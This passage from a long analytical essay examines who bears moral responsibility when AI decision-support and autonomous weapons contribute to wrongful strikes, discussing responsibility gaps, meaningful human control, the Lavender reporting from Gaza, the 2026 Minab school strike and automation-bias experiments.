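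It works less well when the risk was worth taking. Suppose human crews hit civilians by mistake in 30 of every 10,000 strikes, and a new weapon does so in only 10. A commander who chooses the new weapon spares many civilians, but can still be sure that some strikes will kill civilians by mistake. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, argues that somebody is always responsible for such deaths, but that possibly nobody is blameworthy. The deaths can be blameless only if the weapon endangers civilians less than a force without it would, and as little as the technology allows. Filler adds that a commander who rejects a more accurate AI system to avoid moral guilt is also accepting avoidable harm.

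Deaths of this kind leave a responsibility gap only if they seem to call for blame, which is not obvious. When a careful surgeon loses a patient, we expect an explanation but not necessarily someone to blame. The commander in this example can explain to the victims' relatives why the new weapon was the better choice. Like an officer whose shell went astray, the commander cannot explain why their family in particular was hit.

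### The sleeping captain

Military commanders are held responsible for people they cannot constantly watch. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the chain of command can close the responsibility gap. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is relieved of command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin. According to Filler, the navy does not punish leaders for every failure, but it does remove those who have not built a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision.

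The example shows that the duties of an office continue when direct control stops. But losing a command is different from being guilty of what the crew did. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines. A commander cannot discipline a drone, and the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime. Miller argues that machines cannot be criminally liable because they have no intentions.

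The doctrine rests on the moral idea that people with the authority to prevent a harm ought to use it, and that idea still applies. If a commander learns that a type of drone mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles and keeps launching it, the commander is to blame whether or not the drone can commit a crime. This reasoning fails when a commander has formal authority but lacks the information or control to use it. If headquarters has locked the settings and withheld the test results, headquarters is responsible and the officer in the field largely is not.

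### Groups and states

Miller thinks the many people who contribute to a strike can be jointly responsible for it. People act jointly if each does their part to achieve a shared aim. Suppose an analyst reports that a man is planting a bomb, and an operator kills him. The analyst makes the report because the operator will act on it, the operator fires only because of the report, and both want the man dead only if he really is planting a bomb. Each is responsible for the death jointly with the other, and adding people to the group would not divide that responsibility into smaller shares.

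This becomes harder to apply if software replaces the analyst. Miller argues that a machine can imitate a joint action but cannot take part in one, so the operator no longer has a partner who shares the responsibility. The people who tested and approved the software may have to take that share, although they might know nothing about the mission. Filler divides responsibility by authority, holding developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for using the system sensibly in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it.

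Even with such a division, each person may deserve little blame. Five people could each make a slip that would have been harmless by itself, and together the slips could kill forty civilians. A state can then pay compensation, hold an inquiry and change its rules, but it cannot feel remorse, and the families may want to hear from a person. Miller also suggests redesigning official roles to close such gaps. An army could, for example, give one officer the duty to track every known fault in its targeting software. That would make somebody responsible for future failures, but not for failures that happened before the duty existed.

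### Accepting responsibility in advance

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This agreement might be the person's only connection to any harm the machine causes. Ministers sometimes do something similar when they resign over a mistake that a junior official made without their knowledge.

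This arrangement could secure answerability, because the victims' families would know whom to ask and the government would know whom to remove, but it could not make the officer blameworthy. Someone who offers to serve a friend's prison sentence does not become guilty of the friend's crime. Free consent weakens Sparrow's complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, but an officer who would lose their career by refusing has no real choice. An army might also find it cheaper to let a volunteer take the blame from time to time than to repair the weapon.

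### Systems that extend a person's will or replace it

Wood's article, first published online in November 2025, focuses on whether a weapon carries out what a person decided, rather than whether a person supervises it. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends an autonomous weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The soldier can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when few civilians will be driving heavy vehicles. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because the soldier has chosen the targets, the place and the time, and the weapon only carries out the plan.

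If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood still considers the soldier in control, like one who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) similarly proposes that commanders use "advance control directives", orders fixed beforehand, to remain responsible for autonomous weapons without constant direct control.

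Wood thinks decision-support systems may be a greater moral hazard than autonomous weapons, even though a person approves every strike. Users of an autonomous weapon have to think about targets and bystanders before they launch it. With decision support, the machine's recommendation often comes first and influences all the thinking that follows. A person who simply defers to it has handed over their will, which Wood calls "will-offloading". This does not happen with every such system, and better design and training can make it less likely.

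That reverses the usual ranking, in which a weapon with no human in the loop is worse than a program that only advises. But Wood's defence of autonomous weapons applies only if users act in good faith, understand the weapon's limits and do not let it learn in the field. Wood also sets a low bar for control, holding that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun but uses that control in a criminally negligent way. On this definition, having control over a weapon does not make its use acceptable and only means there is somebody to blame if the use was wrong.

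People who let something else decide for them are still responsible for the decision. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering artillery fire on an unverified report. An officer who does either could have asked questions and chose not to.

### Advice that nobody can check

Simpson disagrees with Filler about commanders who follow a machine's advice. The title of Simpson's chapter refers to a 2016 match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The program's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it probably decided the game. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Simpson expects military software to produce similarly strange and brilliant advice, such as sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry.

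A commander has no good way to assess such advice, because it contradicts everything that officers learn about tactics. Commanders can judge it only by the system's general reliability, which whoever tested and authorised the system is responsible for establishing. Simpson concludes that a commander who follows the rules for using the system is not to blame if the advice turns out badly. Any blame moves to the institution that approved the system, and commanders also lose their claim to praise for victories.

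The strength of this argument depends on the system's record. AlphaGo had played thousands of games against itself, but no program has a record of advising leaders in real nuclear crises. An institution that approved one for that purpose would know it could not vouch for the advice, and so would any leader who asked. Simpson's argument therefore gives leaders the least protection in nuclear crises, where escalation would be most dangerous. Even a good record at winning battles would not show that a program can judge how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth.

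### Blaming the nearest person

A government worried about a responsibility gap may make the opposite mistake and blame somebody who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its description of Elish's work that this can happen by accident or on purpose. The examples in an Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

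In Simpson's military example, a ship's defences must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds, and they fire only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop and could be legally liable for a mistake, but has no time to judge any of the targets. Simpson calls putting someone in this position exploitative. It would be fairer to question the people who designed the procedure and told the public that a human approves every shot.

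The nearest person may still have done something wrong. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, the analyst made a serious mistake by having a chatbot write up its guess as an ordinary intelligence report. But if the boarding had gone ahead and led to a clash, blaming only the analyst would have spared everyone who acted on the report without checking its source, and whoever gave analysts such tools without a common standard for verifying the output.

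Filler describes how the same arrangement benefits people at the top. Layers of software, confidence scores and approvals can work as a "moral car wash" that leaves leaders feeling that a strike was technically authorised and not really their own act. They can then plead that they knew too little, while their subordinates take the blame.

### Gap or abandonment

A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame. It differs from an abandonment of responsibility, in which somebody meets those conditions, or at least owes an explanation, but people no longer act as if this were true. The two can look the same to an outside observer because in both cases civilians are dead and nobody has answered for it.

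Failing to hold a guilty officer responsible and having nobody to hold responsible are equally destructive to the rules of war, but Pfaff argues that the difference matters because they need different remedies. In the first case, the remedy is to remove whatever stands in the way, such as secrecy or a reluctant prosecutor. In the second, it is much less clear what to do. Pfaff's suggestions include training everyone from programmers to commanders with the laws of war in mind, and limiting systems that operators cannot stop to situations where those systems perform at least as well as soldiers.

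A responsibility gap can also lead people to abandon the laws of war. Pfaff compares these laws to a rule about arriving at work on time, which people stop following if nobody enforces it. If using machines sometimes really leaves nobody to blame, officers have a reason to use them more often and to blame them even when a person was at fault.

Filler thinks the danger is almost entirely that institutions will abandon their responsibility. On this view, any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and responsibility "is not lost to technology; it is surrendered by leadership". This is too strong as a general claim, because armed forces can test a system carefully and still deploy it with a fault that no reasonable test would have found. But it fits most of the cases above, including the convoy program, whose users could have asked why a notorious road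 now looked safe.

Schwarz writes that years of scholarship have not closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. This sounds like the opposite of Filler's view, but both object to treating legal compliance as enough. Schwarz thinks the debate has become about how to make AI systems meet legal requirements, when "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". Filler likewise warns commanders not to mistake certification for conscience. An army could document every decision and give every system a legally accountable owner without anyone asking whether the killing was right. There would be no gap in legal liability, but people would still have abandoned their responsibility to those they harmed.

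### Two colonels

Two invented cases show how much a commander's moral responsibility depends on what the commander could have known. Colonel Adams and Colonel Baker each command a brigade on a tense border. Targeting software marks six trucks as missile launchers, and each colonel has fifteen minutes to decide whether to strike. Each looks at the screen for ten seconds and orders the strike. The trucks were carrying water for a neighbouring country's aid mission. All six drivers die, and the neighbour, believing the attack was intentional, shells the brigade.

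The software had misidentified water tanks as launch tubes because the sun was low. Adams could have known about this fault, since a warning was one click away and a drone overhead could have checked the trucks in five minutes. Baker could not have known, because the system had no warning and the trucks would have looked like launchers on the drone's camera too.

Adams had control and could easily have learned the truth, so Adams is to blame for the deaths. If the army closes the case as a software error, it abandons its responsibility as well.

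Baker was just as careless, and deserves blame for approving a strike after ten seconds. But a proper check would not have saved the drivers, so it is much harder to blame Baker for their deaths. Whether that leaves a gap depends on what other people did. If testers found the fault and kept quiet, they are to blame. If they did every test anyone could reasonably expect, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths, even if the drivers' families want someone to blame.

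Baker and the government would still have to answer for the strike. They would owe the families an explanation. They would also need to explain the strike quickly to the neighbouring government, because admitting it was a mistake might stop the shelling. In Johnson's Taiwan story, nobody in Beijing disowns the drones' attack on the American carrier, and the war spreads.

Baker's excuse also stops working once an investigation has found the fault and the army has issued a warning. After that, a colonel who makes the same mistake is in Adams's position. An army could keep all its officers in Baker's position by never investigating, but it would then be to blame for its own ignorance.

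## When human approval is a real decision

Colonel Adams and Colonel Baker were both in the loop. Neither strike could go ahead without an order, and each colonel was free to refuse, but an approval given after ten seconds at a screen is hardly a decision. Diplomats and campaigners say such an approval lacks "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 brought the term into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and it spread partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it meant.

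### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined the term more precisely by setting two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understood what it could do and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible for the result. The "system" includes people and procedures as well as software, so an army's whole targeting process can meet or fail these conditions.

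Both conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Whether a process responds to reasons depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose an army bombs a barracks. Its targeting process meets the tracking condition only if the army would have spared the building if the building had been a school. Hitting the right target is not enough, because a process that never checks what a building is will often be right by luck.

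A minefield can fail on tracking, because the mines explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them, but still pass on tracing, because the officer who laid them may have known exactly what they would do. The reverse can happen when a program reliably avoids schools but nobody in the army knows how it recognises them or when it would fail, so no user understands what they are approving.

On this account, approving each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. That it isn't necessary fits Wood's soldier, who chooses the place, the time and the kind of target before launching an autonomous weapon. The account leaves open how much a person must understand and whose reasons are relevant, and a commander in a hurry has very different reasons from a family living near the target. Applying the account to a real approval requires more concrete questions.

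### What to ask about an approval

An investigator could ask what the person saw, how long they had, whether they could refuse, and whether anybody ever did.

The information people see limits the reasons they can respond to. An officer may notice a playground in last week's satellite image, but not if they see only coordinates and the label "naval base". The officer also needs to know how old the information is to understand what they are approving.

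The time a person needs depends on what they have to check. A minute may be enough to confirm that a tank under observation has not moved, but it is not enough to find out who lives in a block of flats.

Officers may have the authority to refuse and still be unable to use it. If approving takes one click and refusing means writing a justification for a general who wants more targets, most people will approve. Automation bias makes refusal even less likely.

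Actual refusals are the best evidence that people can refuse, but they need careful reading. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. Three imaginary reviewers would produce these results:

| Reviewer | Refusals | Wrong targets approved | Right targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 50 | 19 | 49 |
| Checks each target, with some mistakes | 36 | 4 | 20 |

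The reviewer who refuses at random has the most refusals but prevents one mistake, while the careful reviewer prevents 16. A record with many refusals therefore does not prove that anyone is checking. A long record with no refusals is still a warning sign, unless the list has no errors. An army could test whether reviewers are checking by slipping known civilian buildings into a training queue and counting how many they approve.

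### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran shows how quickly review time can shrink. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public. Suppose there were twenty, each working one 12-hour shift, so that ten were on duty at any time. Together they would have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes. If each target had one reviewer, that would be 14.4 minutes per target. In general,

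minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours worked ÷ (targets × reviewers per target).

Having two people review each target would cut the time to 7.2 minutes. Giving each target an hour with one reviewer would take 84 people.

Twenty people is a realistic number. Emelia Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University, that about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven had matched the targeting output of a staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Not everyone on the older staff reviewed targets, but if all 2,000 had shared 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each target could have had 24 hours of somebody's attention.

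The 14.4 minutes per target is a lower bound for twenty reviewers, because it assumes they did all their checking on the day. Armed forces keep lists of enemy bases, radars and headquarters for years, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. If reviewers had already checked half of it, they could have spent almost 29 minutes on each remaining target. The pace also fell. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, puts the total for the first four days at nearly 2,000, so the same staff would have had about 43 minutes per target over the next three days. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

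Preparing targets in advance also creates a risk that the review will be out of date. A building that someone spent a whole day examining in 2012 may since have changed use.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation of the war in Gaza for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that early in the war the army used a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program had learned the traits of known militants, such as frequently changing phones, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people.

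These officers said nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described the role as little more than a stamp of approval. At that pace, one officer working 12-hour shifts could go through all 37,000 names in less than three weeks. Officers could reject a target, but mostly when the program had marked a woman by mistake, which was easy to spot.

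That check could not have improved the list much. Staff had examined a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed. If one in ten of those was a woman, rejecting all the women would remove 370 names and raise the share of correct ones from 90 to about 91 per cent. A man who shared a militant's nickname, or had been given a militant's old phone, would still be on the list.

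If the account is right, people did make a real decision, but about the whole list. About two weeks into the war, after seeing the results of the sample, the army authorised officers to rely on Lavender's output despite the known error rate. Two of the officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that another program signalled when a marked man entered his family home. Whoever approved these policies had more time and knew more than the officer who had 20 seconds, so the deaths trace back to them more clearly. Lavender may have served its commanders' aims well, but it could still fail the tracking condition because the relevant reasons include the lives of people who were never militants.

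The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts may be unreliable. The officers may want to blame the system they worked in or may be generalising from one unit, and the military has a motive to defend itself because it faces accusations of war crimes. But the accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the rules can require an independent examination even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on it. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

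### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The building had belonged to a military base more than a decade earlier. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base and it had become a school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The missile was a precision weapon and hit the building it was aimed at, rather than straying from the base next door.

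Counts of the dead vary. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156, but the listed victims (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, as Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Other figures are higher: at least 165 schoolgirls according to Völkerrechtsblog, more than 170 people according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and 168 children and 14 adults according to Iranian state media, as reported by Egypt Independent. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's totals differ by only one, which makes 156 or 157 the most credible figure.

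The Pentagon had not released its inquiry when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials, who say the military was using old intelligence and believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence were ignored, and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their claims). Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. According to O'Connor, officials have also blamed over-reliance on AI.

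Israel, an ally, did not check the target either. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), two Israeli officials said nobody had discussed it with the Israeli military beforehand.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The mission said the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

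The mission worked without American evidence because Washington did not answer its requests for information. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's legal reasoning, although the author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict. It is also unclear what intelligence US forces had about the site. A Reuters report in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) says the mission found that US forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there, but the officials quoted elsewhere describe only an old record of a base. If US forces were chasing a commander, they may have been in a hurry, whereas a strike on a naval base could have waited.

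### What the person who approved it could have known

If the old record was the reason for the strike, lack of time on the day explains little. The building had been a school for about ten years, and planners prepare targets like fixed bases long before a war. Anyone who opened a recent satellite image could probably have seen the play areas within a minute. It is not public whether the officer who approved the strike saw such an image or only a database entry.

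The warnings matter most for judging whether staff could refuse a strike. Some staff evidently could object, but senior officials could apparently proceed without acting on their warnings. An objection works as a refusal only if it stops the strike until someone has answered it. There are no public figures on how many targets, if any, reviewers rejected that day.

Much of the public argument has been about whether a human made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had done so in the Minab strike (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said much the same about military use of the company's model Claude. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.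 According to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), the US military was reportedly still using Claude in the Iran campaign although President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Even if all three statements are true, we learn little from them about control. A person who clicks on a recommendation has formally made the final decision. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on a false record. Amodei's uncertainty matters for tracing, because a company that cannot learn how customers used its model in a strike cannot help explain the strike. The army might still be able to explain it if it kept records of what the software recommended and what each person did next.

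### Whether AI caused the strike

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for the school strike in Iran. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises their view that analysts overlooked clear signs of a school. A close precedent dates from May 1999, before such software existed, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war over Kosovo and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the military's databases still listed it at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

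The American failures behind the Minab strike had also built up over years and in several layers, according to an official cited by Egypt Independent. The military's main database of foreign sites, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, has known flaws, and its replacement is late. Staff cuts may have made errors harder to catch. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon planned to close the offices that help commanders avoid civilian deaths, and Shanahan has described targeting as a career in decline. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing staff would have checked this school. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged.

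On the evidence available, the old record and the failure to recheck it explain the strike better than a fault peculiar to AI. The case against AI rests mainly on Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, but a Revolutionary Guard naval base would probably have been on any list of opening targets, with or without AI. Still, a recommendation can make an old record look new, and a reviewer may assume that the software has already compared it with newer images. Feldstein adds that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can do outsized damage. The unpublished inquiry could change this assessment, particularly if it shows that the software hid the record's age or ranked the site above others that people had checked.

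Even if AI only speeds up targeting, it can still contribute to wrongful strikes. Suppose that one entry in every 1,000 in a target database is wrong. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days, and after the first mistake it can stop and recheck the rest of the list. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about one wrong target a day, and may have struck hundreds more places before anybody understands what went wrong. Speed also makes staff cuts more harmful. By the formula above, halving the number of reviewers and doubling the number of targets leaves a quarter of the time for each target.

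Better data on whether AI makes strikes safer would help decide between these readings, but little exists. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the software arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began, and that alone could have led to more deaths. But the study is evidence against the claim that such software by itself makes war more precise.

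### What changed afterwards

In a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July, a US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators gave their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that in July members of Congress pressed for publication. The official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay to a need to examine the failures further. That may be true, since the problem took years to develop, but the families have had no explanation in the meantime. The government is abandoning responsibility, rather than facing a responsibility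 gap, because it knows who approved the strike and has chosen not to say.

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The additional AI could help. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. This might well have caught the mistake with the school, because a public map does not depend on the military's old database. Searching the same database again would probably have confirmed the error. Flags are useful only if enough people are available to investigate them and the strike is delayed until they do.

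Lewis thinks checking the result of a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. An army that does not investigate its strikes cannot tell whether its software is making those strikes better or worse. Lewis also says militaries rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm, so companies do not supply them.

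## How people judge and feel responsible when a machine advises them

An officer may accept a bad recommendation even with enough time, a recent image and full authority to refuse. Critics of military AI often cite psychology experiments as evidence that people hand over their judgement and responsibility to machines. But these experiments measured three different effects: some recorded whether people followed wrong advice, some asked people how responsible they felt, and some asked onlookers how much blame somebody deserved.

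Any of these effects can occur without the others. A reviewer who copies a machine's mistake may feel terrible about it, and one who checks everything may still feel that the machine shared the decision. Feelings also do not determine who is responsible, since a drunk driver is to blame for a crash even if he feels no guilt.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The second form could matter in a case like the Minab strike, if reviewers assumed that software would flag an outdated record. However, the main experiments on military tasks tested only the first form.

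*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. With an AI adviser, people who knew least about AI changed their answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

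These figures show how often people changed their minds, which was not always a mistake. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants had answered only 53 per cent of the practice questions correctly, so they were nearly guessing and had little accuracy to lose by following the advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm in simulated drone missions. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether the mark had been enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

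| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children. Making the robot look human made little difference. Online, people reversed 65 per cent of their answers even when the adviser was a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

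Deferring to the robot was reasonable for participants who believed it was better at the task. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the robot should be right in 61 per cent of their disagreements [0.28 × 0.8 ÷ (0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.2)], so changing the answer makes sense. The online participants did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. They were mistaken to believe this without evidence, and they could not discover the mistake because nobody told them which answers were correct. A reviewer who never learns what a strike hit is in a similar position.

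Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures and that they tested no experts. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so they could not test whether people defer more to machines than to other people. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, a thoroughly tested human adviser changed more minds than a thoroughly tested AI, but when the advisers were still in training, the AI changed more. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be the ordinary weight people give to a second opinion.

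A real targeting system should be right much more often than a coin toss, but that accuracy could make its users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Time pressure has a similar effect. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people managing unmanned vehicles detected fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25.

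### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier questions, where careful viewers could work out the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials with an AI adviser, compared with 9 per cent for the public.

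Those percentages understate the problem because the AI was right in about half of the trials. In trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated from a statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates are still too low because they include people whose first answer was already wrong, who had no correct answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as those given during practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public), wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

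The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

Training may explain some of this, since West Point teaches every cadet about AI and its responsible use. But the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Still, showing that training caused it would require a trial that gave the training to only some cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none had yet served as an officer.

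The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This comparison is misleading because the 45 per cent seems to include cadets who already had the right answer. The 516 cadet trials counted are close to the number of all easy trials with an AI adviser. A rough correction, again using the practice scores, suggests that right advice contradicted a wrong answer about 59 times and that cadets accepted it 29 times. They would then have rejected useful advice about half the time, which is still a serious failing if the machine is reliable.

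People may be especially wary of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority. None mentioned following it blindly, though people do not always notice what has influenced them. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, participants who gave in to the robot remained about as unsure as before, so someone can follow a machine without much faith in it.

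### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of people rejecting good machine advice. They write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew overruled it.

In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, notes that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. But the data Aegis collected were accurate and showed the airliner climbing steadily.

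The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal, possibly from a plane still on the ground, and labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. A petty officer then reported several times that it was descending towards the ship, although the petty officer's own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without looking at his own console, and later said of the crew members who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

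The inquiry's medical experts suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story overlook whatever does not fit it. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), explains the mistake differently. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew accurately described the jet instead of the airliner. If so, the system had the right data but made it easy to read the data for the wrong aircraft.

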